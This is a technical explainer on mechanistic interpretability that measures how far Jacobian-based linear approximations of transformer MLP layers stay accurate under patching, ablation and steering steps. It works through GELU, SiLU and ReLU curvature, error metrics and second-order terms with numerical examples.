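# How far inputs can move before linear approximations of transformer MLPs break down

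## What a linear prediction of an MLP is and how its error is measured

A linear approximation of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a matrix that predicts how the MLP's output will change when its input changes. MLPs and attention layers are the two kinds of layer in a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal computations behind a model's behaviour, use these matrices to estimate the effect of an intervention without running it, or to follow a signal through the model by multiplying matrices. The approximation is exact only for vanishingly small changes. Most interventions are larger than that, so researchers need to know how large the error is, which depends partly on how they measure it.

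### The MLP and its Jacobian

A transformer holds one vector, called the residual stream, for each input token. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, while an MLP acts on each token's vector separately. Most models normalize each layer's input (rescale it to a standard size). In the formulas below, x is the vector that reaches the MLP's first matrix, after any normalization.

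In its plain form an MLP computes

f(x) = W_out s(W_in x + b) + b_out

The matrix W_in maps x to a hidden layer, typically with four times as many neurons as x has entries. Each neuron has one pre-activation, an entry of z = W_in x + b. The nonlinearity s, usually a smooth function such as GELU or SiLU, or ReLU, which has a kink, acts on each pre-activation separately, and W_out maps the results back to the width of the residual stream. Many current open models instead use a gated MLP from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), W_out (s(W_gate x) ⊗ W_up x), in which each hidden unit multiplies a nonlinear gate by a linear value. These models include Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

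Now add a small vector d to the input. The pre-activations move by exactly W_in d, because that stage is linear. Each neuron's output then moves by roughly its slope s'(z) times the shift in its pre-activation, and W_out, linear again, combines the results. Multiplying the three stages gives the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, and with it the prediction:

J = W_out diag(s'(z)) W_in

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J d

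Here diag(s'(z)) is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025), which applies control engineering to neural networks, derives the same product of slopes and weights and calls x the operating point, as engineers do. All of the error comes from diag(s'(z)), because the prediction holds every slope at its value at x, but the slopes change as the pre-activations move.

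### Why anyone wants a matrix here

An attention head computes a pattern A, which gives the weight that each token places on every earlier token, and then moves vectors along that pattern through fixed weight matrices. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that once A is fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream. Paths through several heads then become products of matrices, which a researcher can multiply out and inspect. According to the paper, the GELU inside an MLP prevents this. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so the method leaves out most of the model.

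The Jacobian gives a linear map for the MLP, but only for one input at a time. Leaving normalization aside, the path from a token's embedding through an attention head and an MLP to the logits (the scores that the model assigns to each possible next token) has the effect W_U W_out diag(s'(z)) W_in W_OV W_E. Here W_E embeds the token, W_OV is the head's combined weight matrix and W_U turns the residual stream into logits. The weight matrices are fixed, but the diagonal factor depends on the input, so the product is different for every input and describes only changes around that input.

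A matrix also lets us analyze all directions at once. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) computed the Jacobian of entire layers of Llama 3.1 8B, attention and MLP together, then symmetrized it and found its eigenvalues. In a direction with an eigenvalue of −1, the layer's response cancels what the previous layer wrote. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. Finding those directions by trial would take thousands of separate interventions, but the Jacobian's results are only as accurate as its linear predictions at the step sizes that occur in the model.

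### Two neurons by hand

As an example, an MLP has two inputs, two GELU neurons, two outputs and no biases. The first neuron receives x₁ and the second receives x₁ − x₂. The MLP's first output is the sum of the two neurons' activations, and its second output is their difference. The input is x = (1, 1).

The pre-activations are z = (1, 0). GELU has value 0.841 and slope 1.083 at 1, and value 0 and slope 0.5 at 0. So f(x) = (0.841, 0.841), and the rows of the Jacobian are (1.583, −0.5) and (0.583, 0.5).

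Let d = (1, 0), which raises both pre-activations by 1. The Jacobian predicts an output change of (1.583, 0.583). We find the true change by evaluating GELU at the new pre-activations, 2 and 1. The first neuron's output rises by 1.113, close to the predicted 1.083, and the second's rises by 0.841, compared with a predicted 0.5. The output therefore changes by (1.955, 0.272), and the linearization error, the true change minus the predicted one, is (0.371, −0.312). Nearly all of this error comes from the second neuron, whose pre-activation started at 0, where GELU's slope changes fastest.

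### Patches, ablations and steering vectors

In practice, d comes from an intervention on a running model. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and a matched corrupted one, then reruns it on one of them with a single internal activation replaced by its value from the other run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) defines the effect as the gap in performance between the corrupted run and the patched run. The step d is the difference between the two activations. Patching in the opposite direction reverses d without changing its length, but the linear prediction then uses the slopes at the other end of the segment between the two activations, so its error generally differs.

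An ablation removes an activation, most simply by setting it to zero, so that d = −x. Elhage and colleagues zeroed the outputs of attention heads while holding the attention patterns at recorded values. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations.

Steering adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the residual stream while the model generates text, so the step is d = αv. A common way to compute v is to average the differences between activations on examples that show a behaviour and examples that show its opposite.

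The relative size of a steering step depends on the activation's norm as well as the coefficient. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the mean norm of the residual stream at the layer they steered: about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a unit vector with a coefficient of 35 is therefore a step of about 2% of the activation's norm in Qwen, 5% in Gemma and 100% in Llama. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that researchers conventionally report coefficients in raw units, and gives the growth of the norm with model size as a reason to normalize them. Among the three models above, however, the largest has by far the smallest norm, so model size is a poor guide to the norm across families.

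The relative step t = ‖d‖/‖x‖ fixes this by dividing the norm of the change by the norm of the activation it is added to. Setting an activation to zero always gives t = 1. Patching between two activations with equal norm and cosine similarity 0.9 gives t ≈ 0.45, which is not small, even though the two vectors would usually be considered very similar.

Published strengths are close to t but not identical to it, and the differences matter in comparisons:

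- *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies a unit vector by α times each token's own norm, so α is t. The sweeps there run from 0 to 1.
- Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the norm of the added vector by the mean residual norm at that layer. Individual tokens then receive larger or smaller relative steps than the reported number. In Qwen the mean norm is about 1,577 over the prompt but about 840 over generated tokens, by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's figures, so a coefficient of 1,000 means roughly t = 0.63 in one place and 1.19 in the other.
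- *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) takes as its unit the observed difference between the model's average activations on frightening and neutral scenes. Those differences have norms of 33 to 59 where the residual stream has norms of 244 to 391, so one unit is about t = 1/7.
- Patrawala and colleagues state their steps as a fraction of what the previous layer added to the stream. Converting that to t requires the ratio of this contribution's norm to the norm of the whole stream.

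### Ways to score the error

The linearization error is E = f(x + d) − f(x) − Jd. Its norm means little without a reference quantity, and the literature uses several.

One can divide ‖E‖ by the norm of the predicted change, ‖Jd‖, as *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) does for a scalar output, because computing the true change requires running the intervention that the prediction was supposed to replace. Patrawala and colleagues divide by the norm of the true change instead. If the Jacobian predicts no change and a large one occurs, the error is infinite relative to the predicted change but 100% of the true change. If the Jacobian predicts a large change and none occurs, these two values are swapped.

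The cosine between the predicted and true changes measures direction alone. A prediction twice too long still scores a perfect 1.

Finally, one can measure the error in a single number computed from the model's output. In patching studies this is often a logit difference, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The choice of number can add a nonlinearity. *How to use and interpret activation patching* advises using at least one metric that is roughly linear in the logits, since probability is exponential in them. For example, if two candidate answers start with equal logits, the probability of the first has a slope of 1/4 in the logit difference. If the difference then rises to 4, a linear prediction gives a probability of 1.5, while the true value is 0.98. This error comes entirely from converting logits to probabilities, not from the MLP.

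The two-neuron MLP shows how much these scores can differ. The table compares the step already worked out with a zero-ablation of the input, d = (−1, −1). For the zero-ablation, the Jacobian predicts a change of −1.083 in each output, while the true change in each is −0.841. The last row treats the second output as the logit difference of interest.

| Measure | d = (1, 0) | Zero-ablation |
|---|---|---|
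| Relative step t | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Error as a share of the predicted change | 29% | 22% |
| Error as a share of the true change | 25% | 29% |
| Cosine between predicted and true change | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| Error in the second output, as a share of its true change | 115% | 29% |

The first step has the larger error relative to the predicted change, but the ablation has the larger error relative to the true change. The ablation's cosine is 1 even though the prediction is 29% too long. The first step has a cosine of 0.977, yet its predicted logit difference is more than twice the true one, because the two neurons' contributions largely cancel in that output while the error does not. A different readout, which weights the two outputs by 0.312 and 0.371, would show no error for the same step. An error figure is therefore hard to use unless its denominator and readout are stated.

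### Error at the MLP and error at the model's output

The errors described so far are measured at the output of the MLP whose input was changed. Many studies instead examine the effect on the model's final output, after all the remaining layers have run. The error there can be smaller, because later layers may be insensitive to the part of the MLP's output that the Jacobian mispredicts, or larger, because they may respond nonlinearly to a change that the MLP passed on almost linearly.

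Calculus separates the two contributions. Let y = x + f(x) be the residual stream after the MLP (again without normalization), and let M(y) be a scalar at the end of the model. The Hessian of M with respect to x, the array of second derivatives that governs the leading error, is

(I + J)ᵀ H_M (I + J) + Σ_k g_k H_k

where I is the identity matrix, H_M is the Hessian of M with respect to y, g is the gradient of M with respect to y, and H_k is the Hessian of the MLP's k-th output. The second term is the MLP's own curvature, weighted by how much each output matters downstream. The first term remains even if the MLP is perfectly linear.

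Zhang and Wang compared the two levels for MLP neurons in three model families. The curvature of the final score with respect to a neuron's pre-activation was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The correlation between the two curvatures is more informative than this ratio, which depends partly on the units of the final score. The correlation was 0.04, so the curvature of a neuron's activation function gave almost no information about how far off the final prediction would be.

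The relative error changes even one step past the MLP. With d = (1, 0) in the two-neuron example, the error is 25% of the true change in the MLP's output but only 16% of the true change in the residual stream after it, because the stream also carries d forward without error. Reading a circuit as a chain of matrices requires knowing the error at each MLP, while ranking components by their effect on an answer requires knowing the error in the final output.

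### Two checks

Both checks follow from the Taylor expansion. For a smooth function with a scalar output, Zhang and Wang write the linear prediction's error as ½ dᵀHd, where d is the step and H is the Hessian, plus a remainder that grows with the cube of the step's length. The same holds for each output of a smooth MLP.

If the quadratic term dominates, halving the step should cut the absolute error to a quarter and the relative error to about a half. In the two-neuron example, starting from d = (1, 0), the norm of the error goes from 0.485 to 0.137, 0.036 and 0.009 as the step halves three times. The successive ratios are 3.5, 3.8 and 3.9, so the full step is somewhat outside the quadratic regime. A ratio near 8 means that the second-order term vanishes in that direction and the cubic term dominates. If the error only halves, the most likely cause is a wrong Jacobian. ReLU networks behave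 differently. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018) point out in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* that these networks are exactly linear within a small enough step, so the error drops to zero once no neuron crosses its kink. Very small steps are unreliable in low-precision arithmetic because the true change is then a difference between two nearly equal numbers.

Evaluating the model at both x + d and x − d separates the even-order and odd-order parts of the error. The average of the two outputs, minus f(x), gives the even-order part, because all odd-order terms, including the first-order ones, cancel. Its leading term is ½ dᵀHd, and computing it takes three forward passes and no Jacobian. Half the difference f(x + d) − f(x − d), minus Jd, gives the odd-order part.

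The second check can show that a small error is partly luck. In the example, the first neuron's error for d = (1, 0) was only 0.030 because its even-order part, 0.136, and its odd-order part, −0.106, mostly cancel. Reversing the step changes the sign of the odd-order part, so the two add up to an error of 0.242, eight times as large. This check suits steering vectors, since applying one with a negative coefficient is an ordinary intervention. Patches need more care, because reflecting the other prompt's activation through x may give a vector that doesn't correspond to any prompt.

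## How far one GELU, SiLU or ReLU neuron stays linear

The Jacobian's error comes from treating each neuron's slope as fixed. If a step moves a neuron's pre-activation from z to z + u, the error in its output is s(z + u) − s(z) − s'(z)u, where s is the activation function. How fast this error grows with u depends on the curvature s''(z), the rate at which the slope changes.

### Where the three functions curve

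GELU multiplies its input by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. With φ(z) for the normal density, *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) derives

GELU'(z) = Φ(z) + zφ(z)

GELU''(z) = φ(z)(2 − z²)

GELU's curvature peaks at 0.80 at z = 0, falls to zero at z = ±√2 (about ±1.41), reaches its minimum of −0.11 at z = ±2, and then returns toward zero as the Gaussian density shrinks. As z increases, the slope starts near 0, dips to −0.13 at z = −1.41, passes 0.5 at zero, climbs to 1.13 at z = 1.41 and settles at 1. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) gives the same extremes up to rounding. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), which introduced the function, describes it as curved at all points, but the curvature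 is zero at z = ±1.41.

SiLU multiplies its input by the logistic sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) instead. It matters most for current models because, according to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU, the gated MLP built on SiLU, is still the most widely adopted gated variant. Rearranging a formula in *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition* (2017) gives its curvature, with σ short for σ(z):

SiLU''(z) = σ(1 − σ)(2 + z(1 − 2σ))

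SiLU's second derivative is 0.5 at zero, changes sign at z = ±2.40, and reaches its lowest value, −0.04, near z = ±3.44. SiLU therefore curves less sharply than GELU at zero but stays curved over a wider interval. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that SiLU's slope has a maximum of about 1.1 and a minimum of about −0.1, which occur at the two sign changes.

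ReLU has slope 0 below zero and slope 1 above it, so it has no curvature except at the hinge at zero, where the slope is undefined. For a neuron with pre-activation z, a linear prediction is exact for any step u away from the hinge, and for a step toward it if |u| ≤ |z|. If a step crosses the hinge, the error is |u| − |z|. For example, if a neuron at z = −1 moves up by 3, its output rises from 0 to 2, but the linear prediction stays at 0.

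*ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) writes all three functions as zσ(βz), where β = 1 gives SiLU, β = 1.7 comes close to GELU, and ReLU is the limit as β approaches infinity. Since zσ(βz) equals SiLU(βz)/β, raising β shrinks SiLU's graph without changing its shape. Distances along z shrink by a factor of β, and curvatures grow by the same factor. Dividing SiLU's inflection point of 2.40 by 1.7 gives GELU's 1.41, and multiplying its peak curvature of 0.5 by 1.7 gives 0.85, close to GELU's 0.80. The total curvature stays the same because the slope always goes from 0 to 1, but a larger β concentrates it in a narrower range. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) sharpens GELU in the same way and notes that the second derivative is then large only within about 1/β of zero.

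### From curvature to a linear range

For a small step the error is about ½s''(z)u², and the prediction is s'(z)u. Dividing one by the other gives a relative error of |s''(z)||u| / (2|s'(z)|). Setting this equal to a tolerance e gives the linear range:

|u| ≈ 2e |s'(z)| / |s''(z)|

At z = 0, GELU's true change is uΦ(u) and the predicted change is u/2, so the exact error relative to the prediction is 2Φ(|u|) − 1. It reaches 10% at |u| = 0.13 and 50% at 0.67. For SiLU, the exact relative error is tanh(|u|/2), which reaches 10% at 0.20 and 50% at 1.10. The approximate formula gives 0.13 and 0.63 for GELU and 0.20 and 1.00 for SiLU, so it is accurate here even at fairly large tolerances.

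Elsewhere the estimate can be far off, because it uses only the curvature at the starting point. The exact error is the integral of (u − v)s''(z + v) over v from 0 to u, which adds up the curvature along the whole step and gives the most weight to curvature near the start. The estimate can therefore be wrong when a step begins in a nearly straight stretch and enters a sharply curved one, or when it crosses stretches of opposite curvature whose contributions cancel.

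The table gives linear ranges for an error tolerance of 10% of the predicted change. The last two columns, computed from the exact functions, show where the error first reaches 10% as the input decreases and as it increases.

| Function and start | Slope | Curvature | Range by formula | Exact range down | Exact range up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU, z = −2 | −0.085 | −0.108 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
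| GELU, z = −1 | −0.083 | 0.242 | 0.069 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| GELU, z = −0.752 | 0 | 0.431 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU, z = 0 | 0.500 | 0.798 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| GELU, z = 1 | 1.083 | 0.242 | 0.90 | 0.56 | no limit |
| GELU, z = 2 | 1.085 | −0.108 | 2.0 | 2.0 | no limit |
| GELU, z = 3 | 1.012 | −0.031 | 6.5 | 3.5 | no limit |
| SiLU, z = −2 | −0.091 | 0.050 | 0.36 | 2.1 | 0.27 |
| SiLU, z = −1.278 | 0 | 0.218 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
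| SiLU, z = −1 | 0.072 | 0.302 | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| SiLU, z = 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| SiLU, z = 1 | 0.928 | 0.302 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| SiLU, z = 2 | 1.091 | 0.050 | 4.4 | 1.4 | no limit |
| SiLU, z = 3 | 1.088 | −0.032 | 6.7 | 2.8 | no limit |

The ranges are widest for positive z. From z = 3, a neuron can move up any distance without the error reaching 10%, and can move down to about zero before it does. The formula gets the lower limit wrong because the downward step enters the curved region around zero. A ReLU neuron at z = 3 reaches 10% error at a downward step of 3.3, which is between the values for SiLU and GELU, so all three behave similarly at this distance from zero.

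Whether a range has "no limit" depends on the tolerance. Far to the right the true slope is 1, but the slope at the starting point can be as high as 1.13, so the predicted change can stay somewhat too large however far the input moves. For GELU starting at z = 2, the excess approaches 7.9% of the predicted change. With a 5% tolerance, the range would end after a move of about 1.4.

SiLU and GELU each have zero slope at their lowest point. The Jacobian predicts no change in output there, so any change is an infinite error relative to the prediction. *Nonlinearity-Aware LoRA* (2026) puts SiLU's lowest point at z = −1.27846, where the output is −0.28. GELU's is at z = −0.7518, where the output is −0.17. If a GELU neuron's input rises by 0.5 from that point, its output rises by 0.069, and the Jacobian predicts none of this rise.

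A neuron with a narrow relative range can still have a small absolute error. Moving a GELU neuron up by 0.5 from z = −3 gives an error of 92% of the predicted change, compared with 38% for the same step from z = 0. The absolute errors are 0.006 and 0.096, so if the two neurons have equal output weights, the one at zero adds about 17 times as much to the layer's error.

### A GELU neuron at z = −1

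At z = −1, GELU has value −0.159, slope −0.083 and curvature 0.242. The curve is still falling there but soon reaches its minimum and starts rising. The table compares the true change with the linear prediction and with a quadratic one, which adds ½s''(z)u².

| Step u | True change | Linear prediction | Quadratic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0070 | −0.0083 | −0.0071 |
| 1 | +0.159 | −0.083 | +0.038 |
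| 2 | +1.000 | −0.167 | +0.317 |
| 10 | +9.159 | −0.833 | +11.265 |
| −1 | +0.113 | +0.083 | +0.204 |
| −2 | +0.155 | +0.167 | +0.651 |

For a step of 0.1, the linear prediction overshoots the true change by 19%, and adding the quadratic term reduces the error to about 2%. The linear prediction has the wrong sign for every upward step longer than 0.46, including a step of 1, because the output returns to its starting value at 0.46 and then rises above it. The quadratic prediction turns positive only at 0.69, so it also has the wrong sign for steps between 0.46 and 0.69. For steps of 1 and 2 it has the right sign but predicts only 24% and 32% of the true change, because it keeps the curvature at 0.242, while the true curvature rises as the neuron moves from −1 toward zero.

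For downward steps, the quadratic term is too large because the curvature falls as the neuron's input moves further below zero. For a step of −1, the linear error is 0.030 and the quadratic error is 0.091. Adding the quadratic term makes the prediction for this neuron worse for any downward step longer than about 0.6, but improves it for upward steps many times that length.

The step u = 1 takes the neuron to z = 0, as happens to every neuron without a bias when a researcher sets the MLP's input to zero. The linear approximation predicts a change of −zs'(z) and the true change is −s(z), so the prediction is zs'(z)/s(z) times the true change. *Nonlinearity-Aware LoRA* uses this ratio to measure how an activation function responds to rescaling, and gives it for SiLU as 1 + z(1 − σ(z)). The largest value is 1.28, at z = 1.28, so the linear approximation overestimates the effect of zeroing a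 SiLU neuron with positive z by at most 28%. For GELU the maximum is 29%.

Negative neurons have no such bound. The ratio is negative below the point of zero slope, so the Jacobian gives the wrong sign for the ablation effect. For a SiLU neuron at z = −3, it predicts a change of −0.264, but the true change is +0.142. The sign is also wrong for a GELU neuron at z = −3, but the predicted change (−0.036) and the true change (+0.004) are much smaller.

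### Large steps

GELU and SiLU both approach ReLU as z moves away from zero. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* shows that for positive z, the gap between GELU(z) and z is at most φ(z), the standard normal density, which is 0.004 at z = 3. SiLU converges more slowly, and its gap at z = 3 is still 0.14. GELU never differs from ReLU by more than 0.17, and SiLU never differs from ReLU by more than 0.28. For steps several units long, treating the neuron as a ReLU gives nearly the right answer.

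The error then has a simple limiting form. For a long upward step the output ends up at about z + u, and for a long downward step at about 0, which gives

upward: error ≈ (1 − s'(z))u + z − s(z)

downward: error ≈ s'(z)|u| − s(z)

So the absolute error grows quadratically for small steps and linearly for large ones. For the GELU neuron at z = −1, the upward error approaches 1.083u − 0.841, which matches the table to three decimals at u = 10.

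Whether relative error levels off over long steps depends on the direction of the step and the denominator. For long downward steps from any point with a nonzero slope, the error approaches 100% of the predicted change, because the prediction keeps growing while the true change levels off. As a share of the true change, the same error grows without limit. For long upward steps, the error approaches |1 − s'(z)| as a share of the true change and |1 − s'(z)|/|s'(z)| as a share of the predicted change. For GELU starting at z = −1, these limits are 108% and 1,300%.

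This means the halving test described earlier can expose a wrong Jacobian only if the step is halved repeatedly until the neuron is back in its quadratic regime. At z = −1, halving a step from 20 to 10 cuts the error from 20.8 to 10.0, a ratio of 2.1 instead of 4, even though the slope is correct.

The quadratic correction fails at large steps because it keeps growing with u² after the linear prediction's error has started to grow only linearly. From z = 0, the quadratic prediction is worse than the linear one beyond a step of about 2.5 for GELU and 3.8 for SiLU. Moving up from z = −1, GELU's quadratic prediction is too low until u ≈ 8.1 and too high after that, and its error exceeds the linear prediction's beyond about u = 17.

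Higher-order terms don't solve this. For a step of u = 2 from z = −1, adding the cubic term raises the predicted change in GELU from 0.317 to 1.285, but the true change is 1. For SiLU, *Taylor Unswift* (2024) gives the derivative of every order n as zσ⁽ⁿ⁾(z) + nσ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾(z), so any number of terms can be computed. But the sigmoid has singularities at ±πi, and a Taylor series converges only up to the nearest singularity. SiLU's series around z therefore converges only for steps shorter than √(z² + π²), which is 3.14 at z = 0 and 3.30 at z = −1. Beyond that, adding terms eventually makes the prediction worse. GELU has no singularities, so its series always converges, though long steps need many terms.

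### Where pre-activations lie in trained models

How much of this matters in practice depends on where a model's pre-activations lie. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured the share of MLP neurons whose output is exactly zero after a ReLU. It was 96 to 97% in the OPT models, which were trained with ReLU. They also replaced the GELU in Falcon 7B and the SiLU in Llama 7B with ReLU and briefly fine-tuned both models, after which the share was 94 to 95% in Falcon and 62 to 65% in Llama. The distribution of pre-activations hardly changed during fine-tuning, so these figures are also a fair estimate of the share of pre-activations that were negative in the original models. *Mixture-of-Channels* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that about 70% of the inputs to SiLU were negative in the unmodified LLaMA-2.

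When Mirzadeh and colleagues moved ReLU's hinge from 0 to 1 in Llama, 95% of the pre-activations fell below it, so about 30% lay between 0 and 1 and only about 5% above 1. The rows for z = 2 and z = 3, where SiLU tolerates steps of more than 1 in either direction, therefore describe at most one neuron in twenty at a given token. For the 30% between 0 and 1, the 10% range is between 0.20 and about 0.85, depending on the position and the direction of the step.

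Those few neurons can still carry much of the signal. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), the neurons of a gated MLP become approximately bilinear when they are strongly active. The nonlinearity then passes its input through nearly unchanged, so the neuron's output is roughly that input multiplied by the linear value. This multiplication adds an error to the linear approximation that a single-neuron curve doesn't include.

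Large inputs aren't enough to put a model in this regime. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the gate's pre-activations with their values after SiLU for the first token of a sequence, in the MLP that produces that token's extreme activations. If SiLU acted as the identity, the cosine similarity and the ratio of the norms would both be 1. They were 0.97 and 0.81 in LLaMA-2-7B, but 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. SiLU removes at most half of any positive input, so most of the norm of Qwen's pre-activation vector must have come from negative values.

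A deeply negative neuron is easy to predict unless a step is long enough to carry it across the bend, since its slope and output are both close to zero. Such neurons are common. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) often plots pre-activations instead of outputs, partly because highly negative values pile up in a large spike at zero after GELU. Negative values aren't always far from zero, though. In an image network trained with SiLU, *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) found a large share of the pre-activations between −5 and 0, the interval that contains the dip.

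The dip is shallow, but removing it from certain neurons can badly hurt a model's predictions. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) selected the neurons in each layer whose pre-activations were least normally distributed, and set only their negative pre-activations to zero. This changes SiLU's output by at most 0.28 per neuron. Doing it to 2% of the neurons doubled the perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while the same change to randomly chosen neurons had far less effect. These neurons were chosen for being unusual, but the result shows that an error of a few tenths on the negative side is not always negligible.

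Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network*, replaced the GELU in Falcon-7B's MLPs with a linear function fitted to its inputs and outputs, and accuracy on Lambada, a word-prediction benchmark, fell from 75% to 0. But about 65% of each neuron's inputs fall within 18 to 20% of its full input range in Falcon, BLOOMZ and LLaMA2 models. The researchers therefore fitted a separate line for each neuron over its most common inputs and kept the original function for the rest. This let them remove 80% of the MLP parameters, but lowered a 7B model's accuracy by 10.9%. A fitted line minimizes the average error over an interval, whereas the Jacobian uses the tangent at one point, which is more accurate close to that point and usually less accurate further away.

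## Second-order terms of a whole MLP layer

An MLP layer adds up the outputs of thousands of neurons, so its linearization error is the sum of their individual errors. Let wᵢ be row i of W_in and oᵢ column i of W_out: neuron i reads the input along wᵢ and writes its output along oᵢ. A step d shifts the neuron's pre-activation by wᵢ·d. For small shifts, the error of the whole layer is

E ≈ ½ Σᵢ s''(zᵢ)(wᵢ·d)² oᵢ

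Each neuron's second-order term is proportional to the square of the shift in its pre-activation. If one neuron's pre-activation shifts ten times as far as another's, with the same slope and curvature, that neuron contributes ten times as much to the linear prediction and a hundred times as much to the error.

In the two-neuron example from the first section, the step d = (1, 0) shifts both pre-activations by 1. The curvatures are 0.242 and 0.798 and the output vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the formula estimates the error as (0.520, −0.278). The true error is (0.371, −0.312). The estimate has the right signs, but its norm is 22% too large because both curvatures decrease along the step.

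Often only one readout r matters, such as a logit difference. The second-order error in r is ½dᵀH_r d, with the Hessian

H_r = Σᵢ (r·oᵢ) s''(zᵢ) wᵢwᵢᵀ

Each neuron adds a rank-one matrix, with a positive or negative weight, to the Hessian H_r of output r. Storing the Hessians for every output of a layer of width 4,096 would take about 69 billion numbers, but a Hessian-vector product gives H_r d for one direction d without building the matrix.

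### A worst-case bound and why it is loose

Let C be the largest curvature of the activation function, 0.80 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU. No neuron's error can exceed ½C(wᵢ·d)², however long the step. Multiplying by the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector (its spectral norm, written ‖W‖) gives

‖E‖ ≤ ½ C ‖W_out‖ ‖W_in‖ maxᵢ‖wᵢ‖ ‖d‖²

A random layer illustrates how loose this is. It has 4,096 inputs, 16,384 GELU neurons, no biases, and random wᵢ and oᵢ of norm 1, so both matrices have a spectral norm of about 3. The input has norm 64, which makes the pre-activations roughly standard normal. The step is in a random direction and has length 6.4, a relative step of t = 0.1.

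| Quantity | Norm |
|---|---|
| Linear prediction Jd | 8.6 |
| Second-order term | 0.58 |
| Bound using the actual shifts wᵢ·d | 2.7 |
| Bound using only the length of d | 147 |

The full bound is about 250 times the second-order term. Most of the gap comes from assuming that d points in the worst possible direction, which a random step doesn't. The rest comes from assuming that every neuron has the peak curvature, although only neurons near zero have it, and that W_out stretches the combined error as much as it can stretch any vector.

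The output vectors also cancel each other. The norms of the neurons' second-order contributions add up to more than 35, but the contributions point in different directions, so their sum has a norm of only 0.58. The bound accounts for part of this cancellation through ‖W_out‖. Adding up the neurons' largest possible errors would give an even looser bound.

In a trained layer, the share of neurons near zero may be much smaller than in this random one. Mirzadeh and colleagues' figures imply that about 95% of the pre-activations in Falcon 7B, a GELU model, are negative. If only one neuron in twenty had any curvature, the second-order term would shrink to about 22% of its size rather than 5%, because the norm of a sum of randomly oriented vectors grows with the square root of their number.

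### Random and aligned directions

A random step spreads its length over all 4,096 dimensions, so its component along any one neuron's weight vector is typically 6.4/√4096 = 0.1. Among 16,384 neurons, only about one moves by more than 0.4. A step of the same length along one neuron's weights moves that neuron by the full 6.4. For a GELU neuron at z = 0 the two cases are very different:

| | Random direction | Aligned direction |
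|---|---|---|
| Shift in pre-activation | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| Predicted change in output | 0.050 | 3.2 |
| True change in output | 0.054 | 6.4 |
| Error as a share of the predicted change | 8% | nearly 100% |
| Error as a share of the true change | 7% | 50% |
| Second-order estimate of the error | 0.0040 | 16.3 |

For the aligned step, the second-order estimate is five times the true error of 3.2. The estimate is good for identifying directions where the linear approximation is likely to break down, but it doesn't reliably give the size of the error once a neuron's pre-activation has moved several units.

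One aligned neuron can noticeably raise the error even in a large layer. For the random step, the layer's error is about 7% of the predicted change. If the step instead points along a single neuron at z = 0, the error rises to 35%, even though the other 16,383 neurons still move by about 0.1 each.

If the weight vectors don't have norm 1, both shifts scale with the norm. For a neuron at z = 0, a random step gives an error of 4% at norm 0.5 and 16% at norm 2, while the error for an aligned step stays close to 100% at both norms. The effect on the whole layer is smaller because larger weights also spread out the pre-activations, leaving fewer neurons near zero. Doubling every norm in the random layer raises its error from 7% to about 9%.

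A trained model's neurons probably respond more to differences between real activations, such as patches and steering vectors, than to random vectors. The linear approximation's error should therefore be larger for patches and steering vectors than for random directions, but how much larger has to be measured.

### Gated MLPs

Each hidden unit of a SwiGLU layer computes h = SiLU(g)·v, where g is the gate's pre-activation and v is the linear value. Both are linear functions of the input, and a step changes them by dg and dv. Expanding the product gives

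linear part: SiLU'(g)·v·dg + SiLU(g)·dv

second-order part: ½SiLU''(g)·v·dg² + SiLU'(g)·dg·dv

The linear parts of all the units together give the layer's Jacobian, W_out (diag(SiLU(g)) W_up + diag(v SiLU'(g)) W_gate). *Chaos in reason* (2026) found that the Jacobian's spectral norm was above 1 in every layer of the network it studied. The average stretch over all directions was also above 1, except in the first few layers.

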